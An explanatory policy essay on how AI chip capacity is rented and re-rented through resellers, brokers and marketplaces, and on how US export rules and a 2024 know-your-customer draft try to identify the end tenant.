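# Resellers, sub-leases and marketplaces in the reporting of who rents AI computing

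## How AI computing is rented and rented again

Training or running a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and many of the companies that do this rent the chips instead of buying them. The tenant, meaning any company or person that rents chip capacity, reaches the machines over the internet and may never learn which building they are in. US rules call this "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), in which the seller provides raw computing, storage and networking, and the customer brings its own software.

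Governments that restrict AI chips, or worry about what people build with them, want to know who rents AI computing. A cloud company has a customer list, but it can be sure only of the company that pays it. That company may have rented the capacity on to someone else, who may have rented it on again. A tenancy report is a notice to a government or an international body of who rents AI computing, where and how much. A report that names only the cloud company's direct customer can miss the user altogether.

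### Who is in the chain

The landlord is at the bottom, supplying the building, power and cooling, and may own none of the chips. Many landlords used to mine bitcoin. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* lists eight such companies, mostly former miners, whose scarce asset is land with a working grid connection.

The chip owner has paid for the servers. It may run them itself, or it may be a leasing company or investor that leases them to someone who can run them, in return for regular payments.

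The operator runs the servers and controls access to them. It sets up accounts, issues credentials, wipes machines between customers, and sells computing time by the chip-hour or as a reserved block. It usually owns or leases the chips. Operators include big general cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google, and "neoclouds", newer firms that do little except rent out GPUs, the type of chip behind most AI work. In *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, Patel and Nishball (2024) counted four giant neoclouds, with CoreWeave by far the largest, and a couple of dozen smaller ones, most with fewer than 10,000 GPUs or none yet running.

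Any company between the operator and the final user is an intermediary. A reseller rents capacity and sells it on in its own name, so it loses money if it can't find a customer. A broker matches a supplier with a renter for a fee, without ever holding the capacity itself. Patel and Nishball compare brokers to estate agents and add that the customer may not be able to see how big the fee is. A marketplace is a platform where many owners list chips and many renters hire them, often by the hour.

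The end tenant is the last renter in the chain, the one whose work runs on the chips. It does not sell computing, though it may well sell a product such as a chatbot.

One company can play several of these roles at once. Microsoft is among the world's largest sellers of cloud computing, and in 2024, according to Patel and Nishball, it was also spending about $200 million a month to rent GPUs from neoclouds. When a neocloud lists Microsoft as a customer, we can't tell from the name alone whether Microsoft's own engineers or its customers are using the machines.

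### Why the roles come apart

AI computing is rented and rented again mostly for commercial reasons, starting with the cost of the hardware. Patel and Nishball estimated in late 2024 that a standard server with eight Nvidia H100 chips cost about $270,000. A thousand chips would fill 125 servers and cost about $34 million, excluding the network that joins them. Owners borrow to cover such sums, and lenders like to see that customers have already promised to pay rent. Measured AI describes the resulting layers as landlords who own the power, neoclouds who hold the lease and customers who guarantee the rent.

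Guaranteeing the rent means signing a long contract, and long contracts lead to resale. Suppose an AI developer reserves chips for two years and finishes its training run after eight months. It must still pay for sixteen months of computing it doesn't need. It may even profit from renting out the remainder. The price index that Measured AI cites for H100s on one-year terms rose from about $1.95 per chip-hour in May 2025 to $2.65 in May 2026. A company that had locked in a price near $1.95, and whose contract allowed resale, could have made about 70 cents per chip-hour by renting out the capacity, or roughly $6 million over a year on 1,000 chips.

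An operator with idle capacity can also rent it out, for example by listing chips on a marketplace during a three-week gap between customers. Some deals are much larger. Contrary Research's *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive the AI Boom* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to spend tens of billions of dollars on capacity leased from its direct competitor xAI. Venture capital firms have also set up clusters for the start-ups they invest in, which puts an investor between the machines and the people using them. These firms sometimes take equity in place of part of the rent.

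AI computing is also rented through local sales partners. A customer may want a contract under its own country's law, an invoice in its own currency and someone to call when a server fails, and a distant operator may find it cheaper to have a local firm provide these. AI chips are already sold through such partners. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors that supply a diffuse network of small resellers around the world and rarely deal with the final customer. The rental market is probably not much simpler.

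In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, published a rule that would have let approved data centres abroad receive large numbers of chips. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), recognised that one party might own the data centre, another guard it, another own the computing hardware, another handle "logical security" (roughly, who can log in) and another use the computing. BIS chose the owner of the chips as the party that should apply for approval. An owner that could not vouch for everything in the application had to tell BIS which other companies were involved in running the site, and any separate company that operated the chips needed its own authorisation too.

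The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule, and it completed the formal rescission in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The passage is still evidence of how the business works, because the agency had looked at data centres and concluded that it could not assume each building housed only one company.

### An example chain

Suppose a landlord in Malaysia has a hall full of servers. The operator owns the servers, which hold 1,000 H100-class chips, and has reserved all the chips for a reseller in Singapore. The reseller doesn't need the chips itself, so it pays a broker to find a customer. The broker finds an AI developer in a third country, which is the end tenant. Malaysia is the host state, the country where the data centre stands.

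| Link | Contract | Name on file |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord and operator | Long lease of space, power and cooling | The landlord has the operator |
| Operator and reseller | Two-year reservation of 1,000 chips | The operator has the reseller |
| Reseller and broker | Introduction agreement, with a fee if a deal follows | The broker has the reseller and the end tenant |
| Reseller and end tenant | Service agreement for some or all of the chips | The reseller has the end tenant |

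Access follows the chain of contracts. The operator gives the reseller an administrator's account, which the reseller uses to create log-ins for the end tenant. Payments go in the opposite direction, from the end tenant to the reseller, then to the operator, and then to the landlord. The broker collects a separate fee. At $2.65 per chip-hour, the whole block would cost about $23 million a year. All the parties have been truthful, and every file is accurate.

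Now suppose that a Malaysian official visits the building and asks for the customer records. The landlord can produce the operator's name and the operator can produce the reseller's. The only parties with the end tenant's name on file are the reseller, which is in Singapore, and the broker, which could be anywhere. (What the operator might work out by watching its own machines is a separate matter from what it has on file.)

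A longer chain would make this worse. If the developer rented half its chips to a fourth company, the reseller's records would also be out of date, and the reseller would have no particular reason to find out about the new rental.

### What a tenancy report would contain

Avellar and Grunewald have drafted something close to a template, although they designed it for companies that buy chips. Their standard form would identify the customer and its beneficial owners (the people or companies that ultimately own it), and list its corporate affiliations, the sites where it will use the chips, and what it will use them for. It would also include the results of checking the customer against US sanctions and export blacklists, any warning signs and how the seller resolved them, and an overall risk rating.

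For rented computing, the form also needs to give the amount of capacity, the start and end dates, and the intermediaries. A report on the example chain might give the developer's registered name and number, its parent company, the address of the hall in Malaysia, 1,000 H100s for twelve months, model training as the stated purpose, and the names of the operator, the reseller and the broker.

Counts of different chips aren't directly comparable, so US export rules use a common measure called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it handles. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 1,980 times 8, or 15,800. At 16 bits it does half as many operations with twice the bit length,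 so the TPP is the same. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has a TPP of about 15.8 million.

TPP is a measure of speed, so a report that gave TPP without dates could not distinguish an afternoon's rental from a two-year one.

### Why governments want the name

Export control is the most immediate reason. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company that can't buy a chip can try to rent one in another country. BIS restricted this in its November 2026 rule by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that give certain companies "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Indirect access covers the sort of chain described above.

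Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the threshold as a combined 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. If the developer in the example had a Chinese parent and rented all 1,000 chips, the arrangement would exceed the threshold, and the operator's own customer file would not show this.

Oversight of large training runs needs different information, namely the total computing that one developer uses, wherever it rents. The policy researchers Egan and Heim have argued that the US government should make computing providers check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks must check theirs. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes a broader version of the argument in which providers serve as record-keepers and verifiers for the regulator.

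The 2025 BIS rule set a threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 training operations. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the 1,000 chips in the example would need about eight years to reach it, so this chain alone would not concern anyone watching for giant training runs. Eight chains of the same size could together reach it in about a year in theory, though splitting a run across sites adds overhead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the same problem with billing records, because each provider sees only its own sales and a customer can split its computing among several providers or countries. Egan and Heim propose that each provider keep a running count of a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the count reaches set fractions of a threshold. This works if the customer uses one provider and one name. Otherwise someone has to add up the counts,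 and the total is correct only if every report identifies the end tenant.

The remaining purpose is to check compliance with an international agreement on AI, if states ever make one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments could be confident that nobody was running a covert and dangerous project if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that the chips were doing something else. Tenancy reports would help governments account for the chips but would do much less to verify their use, because a true name and address don't reveal what a program does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes that governments or an international regulator require large providers to log each customer's use and to refuse unverified customers above a set amount of computing.

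No treaty in force appears to require tenancy reports. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no clause on who rents chips. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in the second half of 2026, still place the agreements that would need such monitoring in the future.

The closest existing requirement to report who rents AI computing is probably American. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) began allowing case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters that use this route must give BIS lists of the intended remote users. The lists cover a narrow set of exports and name only intended users, who may differ from the actual ones.

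### How the name gets lost

The simplest way to rent out computing again is in the reseller's own name, as in the example. The operator's customer is then the reseller, a real company with an office, and it would pass any know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a seller collects and verifies a customer's identity and, for a company, who owns it. The reseller has the end tenant's name, and an official who can make the reseller answer will get it. In a longer chain, the official has to ask again at each link.

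A subsidiary or shell company is harder to deal with, because asking the next company in the chain may reveal nothing. The subsidiary or shell is the last company to sign a contract, so on paper it is the end tenant, but the work belongs to a parent or sister company that signed nothing. For instance, Alibaba got access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean shell company under a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns, according to documents described in The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. The missing information is who owns the company, which is recorded in company registries, but some of these are closed to outsiders or out of date. Avellar and Grunewald favour automated screening of corporate records, but concede that a service with incomplete data may miss a sophisticated owner.

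Pooling can hide many users from the operator at once. A marketplace may rent a block of chips, or just list it, and fill it with hundreds of small users who come and go by the hour. The operator may see only one customer for that block, the marketplace. The marketplace may have an account for every user, but an account can contain little more than an email address and a payment card, and reporting every account would give the government too many reports on students and hobbyists. A reporting threshold would exclude the small accounts, but a large user could then avoid being reported by splitting its use across many of them.

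These methods can also be combined. If the developer in the example were a shell company with no engineers, the reseller in Singapore could hand over all its files, and the official reading them would find the shell company's name but not the actual user's.

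## The view that data-centre operators should report

If contracts can hide a tenant, a government can require the data-centre operator to report instead. The operator runs the servers, so on this view it should have to find out who the end tenant is and report the name, however many companies stand between them. Egan and Heim's proposal for checks by computing providers is an early version of this idea, though it deals mostly with a provider's own customers. A stricter version holds the operator responsible for whoever turns out to be using the chips.

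There are few operators to supervise. Even if the number of neoclouds has tripled since Patel and Nishball counted them in 2024, one office could keep a list of operators up to date. A list of resellers would be much harder to maintain, because any company that can sign a reservation and find a customer can become a reseller within a week.

Operators also have trouble hiding. Each of the 125 servers in the Malaysian example can draw about 10 kilowatts. With cooling, the hall needs well over a megawatt, which means a grid connection, a lease and a large electricity bill. The chip seller has export paperwork showing where the servers went. People do smuggle chips, but moving 125 servers by truck is harder than moving a contract to a new company, which takes an afternoon.

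Each resale adds a company to the chain, but the machines stay with the same operator. If the Singapore reseller closes down, its records may be lost, but the operator can still suspend the account that everyone further along the chain depends on. The United States can also refuse to license the chips the operator will want next year, a threat that matters less to a reseller that never buys chips.

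The case for liability, rather than only a duty to report, is that it would give operators a reason to ask questions. An operator that has to report only what is in its files has a reason to keep few records, but less so if it can be punished for what it should have known. Some lawyers thought operators faced a risk of liability even before the latest US rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), a law firm's note, warned that companies that merely house their tenants' servers might be liable for restricted chips or sanctioned users on their premises, including those that arrive through sub-tenants. The firm reasoned that US controls apply to a chip permanently, wherever it goes and whoever holds it.

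### How US rules reached the operator

For years, US export controls covered computing hardware but not its rental. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's note, traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export rules. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. It also took the view that letting a foreign customer use a program on a US server was not an export if the customer couldn't download the program.

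An older provision of Bureau of Industry and Security rules required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country, and gave a Chinese cloud provider abroad as an example. So a Chinese company that wanted its own servers in Malaysia needed a licence for the chips, but no one needed a licence for it to rent the same servers from a Malaysian operator.

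The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first approached operators with a voluntary scheme. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centres join an existing programme for trusted foreign buyers, through which they could get chips faster. In return, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported, BIS might require detailed information about the operator's customers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* adds that the terms could include on-site reviews and new reporting duties.

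Under one Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) condition, approved operators needed permission to rent out raw computing to train the most advanced models for companies headquartered outside a list of countries. They could still rent it to the same companies for inference, which means running a finished model. To comply, an operator had to know both who the tenant was and what the tenant was doing. In November 2026, BIS deleted the category of models that the condition refers to, so the condition may now apply to little.

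BIS also suggested that chip sellers, among other checks, get a written statement from the data centre that the buyer was authorised to operate there, according to an earlier Wiley note, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. This helps catch a buyer with a false address but does little to identify a company that later rents the buyer's chips.

As late as May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop existing use if they otherwise followed the rules, but it changed its position six months later.

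### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is in section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export-control rules. It is an "interim final" rule, so it applies at once while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it to treat remote access more like physical shipments. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

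A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to or for a covered company. A covered company is one based or ultimately owned in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS decides applications case by case. The licence is for the chips, so the rental contract is still not itself an export, and Wiley describes the 2009 position as materially narrowed but not entirely overturned.

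US export controls often do not apply to a foreign-made product if its American content is small enough. Morrison Foerster points out that this exception is not available here, so the controls still apply when the chips are built into a server in another country.

Under US export rules, a change in who uses an item or what it is used for can count as a transfer, even when the item stays in place. Suppose an operator buys 1,000 chips for its own research and a year later rents them all to a Chinese company. The operator would need a licence before the rental began, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

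A data centre that was already supplying covered companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". On that wording, applying in time is not enough, so an operator could miss the deadline because BIS was slow. An operator that sells through resellers may also have signed contracts that give it no right to ask who the resellers' customers are. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so some operators may dispute the requirement altogether.

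BIS requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It considers these less of a threat to national security. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so an operator that relies on this exception has to know which its tenant is doing, and the tenant may be renting through a reseller that doesn't know either. There is also a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments that were already on their way.

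The same rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is high. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files certain reports, but the exemption doesn't cover the control on Chinese tenants. In the running example, a US-owned operator in Malaysia could receive its chips without the country licence but would still need a licence to supply the Chinese-owned developer.

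### Counting to 12 million

A tenant at the threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, would pay nearly $18 million a year at the running example's price of $2.65 per chip-hour. Most operators probably have few such tenants, so it is reasonable to expect them to check each one. A tenant would need fewer newer chips to reach the threshold, about 380 if each had twice an H100's TPP.

The total is counted by site. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as access to more than 12 million TPP at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. It is less clear whether the total is also counted by customer, because the Bureau of Industry and Security preamble refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Wiley use the singular and Morrison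 Foerster the plural.

| Arrangement | TPP supplied | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| One covered tenant, 1,000 chips at one site | 15.8 million | Yes |
| One covered tenant, 500 chips at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million in total | Yes |
| One covered tenant, 500 chips at each of two unlinked sites | 7.9 million at each | No |
| Two unrelated covered tenants, 500 chips each at one site | 7.9 million each, 15.8 million together | Depends on whether tenants are added together |

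A cautious operator would count all its covered tenants at a site together. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest. They also list how the total is calculated among the main issues that industry should comment on.

Because chips are counted by site, a Chinese company could stay below the threshold by renting 750 chips at each of ten unlinked sites. At 40% of peak speed, those 7,500 chips could perform nearly 10^26 operations in a year, close to the abandoned 2025 rule's threshold for the most advanced models. But a single training run across ten distant sites would be slow and awkward. It might also turn the sites into linked data centres, though if the tenant's own software linked them, ten separate operators might not know. Running many copies of a finished model would be easier, since the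 copies needn't communicate much.

Another difficulty arises when two operators share a building. If each rents 500 chips to the same Chinese company, the building supplies 15.8 million TPP, but each operator sees only half of it. The landlord knows both operators but has no reason to know who their customers are. A rule that counts by data centre works best when one company runs the whole site, and BIS recognised in 2025 that this is often not the case.

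### A tenant two steps away

Suppose the developer in the running example has a Chinese parent and the Singapore reseller does not. BIS's preamble covers "direct or indirect access" and computing supplied "to or for" a covered company. The operator supplies the developer indirectly, through the reseller, so using a reseller doesn't take the arrangement outside the rule. The word "for" may also cover a non-Chinese contractor that rents chips in its own name and trains a model for a Chinese client.

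Who must hold the licence depends on when the Chinese use begins. If the company exporting the chips knows about the developer before shipment, it needs the licence. If the chips are already in Malaysia when the reseller signs the developer, the duty to get a licence falls on what BIS calls the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". The reseller might count as an "other party", since its decision changed who used the chips, but it never had the chips to transfer. When the owner and operator are separate companies, either could be responsible, and each might assume the other had applied.

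A company needs a licence only if it has "knowledge". The export regulations have long defined this to include an "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards what it knows or deliberately avoids finding out. According to Morrison Foerster, the test applies at the time of the transaction. For the operator in the example, the results are roughly as follows.

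- If the reseller says that the developer has a Chinese parent, the operator knows.
- If the reseller says nothing, but has no engineers of its own, reserves 1,000 chips and pays its bills from a Chinese company's account, an operator that chooses not to ask probably knows too.
- If the operator asks, checks the answer against company records and receives a convincing false name, it probably doesn't know.

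The harder case is an operator that had no warning signs and didn't ask. BIS states that data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect ownership or control from the covered countries. The reseller is plainly a customer, but whether the reseller's own customer also counts as one is debatable. Because the rule covers indirect access, an operator would be unwise to rely on a check that stopped at the reseller. By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, too short a time for enforcement to have tested the point.

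The operator may also learn of a tenant's Chinese ownership in the fifth month of a two-year contract. A new Chinese tenant would clearly be a change of use, but if the tenant has been Chinese-owned all along, only the operator's knowledge has changed. The safest course would be to suspend the account and go to BIS, at the risk of losing a customer worth $23 million a year.

### Licences and lists of users

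None of this creates a general register of tenants. An operator has nothing to report under section 744.24 if it rents 10,000 chips to French, Indian and Brazilian companies, or 300 H100s to a Chinese one. BIS learns about a tenancy when somebody applies for a licence or when an investigation finds it, and it can attach reporting conditions to the licences it grants.

This matters when the real tenant is hidden. If the Singapore reseller conceals the developer's parent, the operator sees no need for a licence and files nothing, just as it would if it had no Chinese tenants. Under a register, the operator would have to file an entry for the block of 1,000 chips, naming the reseller and whoever the reseller said was using them. Even if the entry named the wrong user, an official could check it against company records and ask why a reseller with four employees needed 1,000 chips.

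The January 2026 rule on chips for China comes closer to a list of users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches conditions to sales that BIS had been expected to refuse. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. A laboratory in the United States that is free of Chinese control must test the chips before export, although the law firm Pillsbury notes that testing a sample of each batch is enough.

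Other conditions concern remote users. The exporter must list the intended users, and the company that receives the chips in China must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the KYC requirement as a duty to vet the buyer's own customers and users, aimed specifically at cloud companies that rent out the chips. On this reading, a buyer that checked only the reseller paying its invoices would fall short, because it would not have vetted the people logging in.

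In January BIS split the work between the exporter, which supplies names before the sale, and the buyer, which screens people afterwards and will often be the operator. If a reseller later finds a new customer, the operator could notice but has no evident duty to send BIS an updated list. Supporters of operator reporting would presumably want the operator to update the list whenever a large tenant arrives or leaves.

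### When the operator doesn't know

The main objection is that an operator may not know who is at the end of the chain. It has a contract with the reseller, the reseller has paid, and the machines are busy. The operator can learn some things by watching its own machines, but usually not the identity of a company's ultimate parent. Punishing the operator for failing to report a fact that only the reseller has would be unfair and might not produce the name either.

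Advocates of the duty can reply that the operator partly chooses its ignorance, because it writes the contract and can make disclosure a condition of resale. In the example, the contract might forbid the reseller to give any customer more than 100 chips until it has told the operator the customer's registered name, ultimate parent and intended use. The reseller would have to put the same term in its own contract, so a developer that rented out half its chips would also have to pass on the new tenant's details. The operator could keep a right to inspect the reseller's records, and could suspend access if a name was missing or false.

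I think that reply mostly works against accidental ignorance.

That is the most common kind, since the reseller in the example was honest and nobody had asked it for the name. Supporters want a law rather than voluntary good practice because an operator that adds such a term on its own may lose the reseller to a rival that asks fewer questions. A duty on every operator would remove that advantage, at least among the operators the law reaches.

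If operators were liable for every wrong name, however careful they had been, many would refuse to allow resale or would allow it only to a few large companies they already trusted. Under the knowledge standard, an operator that asked, checked and was deceived has a defence. But a reseller willing to sign a false declaration can satisfy the contract and protect the operator while leaving the government with the wrong name.

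## The view that each seller should identify its own customer

A reseller that gives the operator a false name breaks a contract, and the operator may never find out. If the law required every seller to identify its own customer, the reseller would be accountable to a government for the same lie. The operator would check the reseller, the reseller would check the developer, and neither would be liable for a company it had never dealt with.

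The company that deals with the renter has the best chance of learning who the renter is. It negotiates the price, signs the contract and sees which bank account the money comes from. It can refuse to issue a log-in until the renter provides incorporation papers. In the running example, the Singapore reseller has probably spoken to the developer's staff, while the operator has only the accounts that the reseller created.

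Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already run something like a KYC check to make sure the seller gets paid. They add that these customers will have their ownership details ready because their banks also require them. It would therefore be normal for a seller to ask a developer about to spend $23 million a year who its parent company is.

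Resellers also have a commercial reason to prefer this arrangement. If a reseller has to give every customer's name to the operator, the operator can offer those customers a lower price and sell to them directly. A reseller that identifies its customers itself can keep the list from the operator and show it to officials when they ask.

This approach is harder to apply to marketplaces. A marketplace that rents out capacity in its own name is a seller and can check its users. But if each chip owner contracts directly with each renter, the owner has to identify the renter, and an owner with eight GPUs may not know how to read a company register. Lawmakers could treat the marketplace as the seller in both cases. A duty on sellers would not cover a broker, which signs no rental contract, even though it has the developer's name on file.

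Banks are the usual model. US banks must identify their customers and the people who own them, check risky customers more closely, and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers split larger sums across days and accounts, a practice known as structuring.

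Sellers of computing might well do the same and ignore the duty until a regulator fined somebody. Governments still think the model is worth copying. In FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), US agencies proposed customer checks for companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value.

### The 2024 proposal

The US attempt to apply this model to cloud computing is based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, order 13984, on 19 January 2021. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could identify them. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, including any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee". President Biden's order 14110, of 30 October 2023, added foreign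 resellers and reports of large AI training runs to what the rules should cover. The 2023 order only directed Commerce to propose identity checks, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says it imposed them.

Commerce published its draft, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. The draft covered any US person selling IaaS and counted US resellers as providers. For example, a Texas company that owned no servers and resold Amazon's capacity would have had to check its own customers, although it could have adopted Amazon's procedures by agreement. BIS considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could use a small seller as easily as a large one.

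Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification programme, with roughly these steps:

1. Before opening an account, find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the checks can stop, unless a foreign owner joins later or the customer resells part of the account to a foreigner.
2. From a foreign customer, collect its name, address, country of incorporation, owners, payment details, email address, telephone number and the places from which it will use the service. Log the internet address, date and time each time someone uses or administers the account.
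3. Check the information against documents or by other means, until there is a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is.
4. If the check fails, refuse the account, restrict it or close it, according to procedures written in advance.
5. Keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or somebody last uses it, recheck them periodically, and require the customer to report new owners.

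BIS estimated that identifying, verifying and recording a customer would take an employee 20 minutes on average. That seems plausible for an honest company with its papers in order, but too low for a shell company in Singapore owned by another in the Cayman Islands.

The draft defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. This definition suits a search for the person behind a small company, but is less suited to export controls, where the question is usually which company is the ultimate parent and where it has its headquarters. If the developer's parent is a large listed company in China, perhaps no individual owns 25% of it. The file might then name an executive with substantial control, and an official would have to work out the corporate structure from there.

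### Reaching foreign resellers through US providers

BIS could not easily inspect a reseller in Singapore, so it proposed to work through the reseller's US provider. The provider would have had to make sure each of its foreign resellers ran an identification programme meeting essentially the same standards as its own. It would also have had to certify those programmes to Commerce every year, list all its foreign resellers, and notify Commerce before supplying a new one. The provider would have had ten calendar days to produce a copy of a reseller's programme if Commerce asked for it.

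The list alone would have been useful, because BIS could not say how many foreign resellers there were when it tried to estimate the cost of the rule. Cloud companies keep that number confidential. BIS was also unsure how many domestic companies the rule might affect, and its estimate ranged from 25 to 1,837.

If a provider received evidence that a foreign reseller had no working programme, or was making no good-faith effort to keep out malicious users, it would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. Once it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 calendar days to end the relationship. Closing the account would presumably have cut off the reseller's other customers too, which would have given the provider some reason not to look hard for evidence.

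Ordinarily, though, the reseller would have kept the tenants' names and sent Commerce only a description of how it checks people. An investigator who already suspected a particular reseller could have asked for its records. The draft was therefore mostly a record-keeping rule, with no general requirement to report tenants.

Large training runs were the exception. A foreign reseller would have had to report one to its US provider, which would have had to report it to Commerce. Suppose the hall in the running example were in Virginia, its operator were American, and the developer's training run were big enough to count. If the reseller signed the developer on 1 March, it would have had 15 calendar days, until 16 March, to report to the operator. The operator would have had until 31 March, 30 days after the transaction, to send the report to Commerce. A provider dealing directly with the developer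 would have had 15 days to report.

The report would have named the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, and given the address, payment details and internet addresses. It would also have described the training run: the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the model of chip, how the developer protected its finished model, and any security breaches in the past four years. The provider would have had 15 days to answer any request from Commerce for more information, and 15 days to correct a report after learning that it was wrong.

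The reporting deadlines can conflict. If the reseller discovered in June that the developer had been doing a reportable training run since March, the reseller's 15 days to report would start in June. The operator's 30 days would have started with the transaction, so the operator would already be late when the reseller's report arrived. BIS would presumably have fixed this in a final version.

BIS also left the technical conditions for reporting, including the size of a reportable training run, to later interpretive rules. The draft covered models that could help with malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities. In one of its worked examples, a company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in another company's facility, and the company doing the training reports, not the landlord.

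If a reseller failed to report, the provider would first have asked it to confirm in writing that it had fixed the problem. If it still didn't comply, the provider would have had to suspend the reseller's service. The provider itself faced a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. On a $23 million contract, the maximum would be $46 million. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

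A provider with a good enough programme for detecting abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, for itself or for a particular foreign reseller. It would still have had to report training runs.

### Where the proposal stands

BIS never put the draft into force. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June 2026 that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government. The November 2026 rule does not set up a general identification programme either.

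The draft has also lost part of its legal basis. Its explicit instructions on foreign resellers and training reports came from the 2023 order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes that order as repealed. The White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025) still listed the 2021 order among the measures for the national emergency over cyberattacks. If BIS revived the draft today, the ordinary checks on foreign customers would have the clearer legal basis. For the reseller provisions, it might have to rely on the word "sub-lessee" in the 2021 order.

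Some supporters of the draft had reservations about parts of it. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations, but wanted BIS to delay the training reports until allies had adopted matching rules. ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), accepted the goal but thought the checks would be ineffective.

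### Operators the proposal would have missed

The draft's requirements began with American providers, so they did not cover a chain of sellers with no American company in it. Foreign subsidiaries of US companies did not count as US providers, because BIS agreed with commenters that the 2021 order did not cover them. A foreign branch did count, because it is legally part of the US company.

| Company supplying the developer from Malaysia | Position under the 2024 draft |
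|---|---|
| US company, directly or through a foreign branch | Must identify the developer |
| Singapore reseller with an account at that US company | The US company must make the reseller identify the developer |
| Second reseller, renting from the Singapore reseller | Unclear |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a US company | Outside |
| Malaysian company that owns its chips | Outside, as are its foreign resellers |

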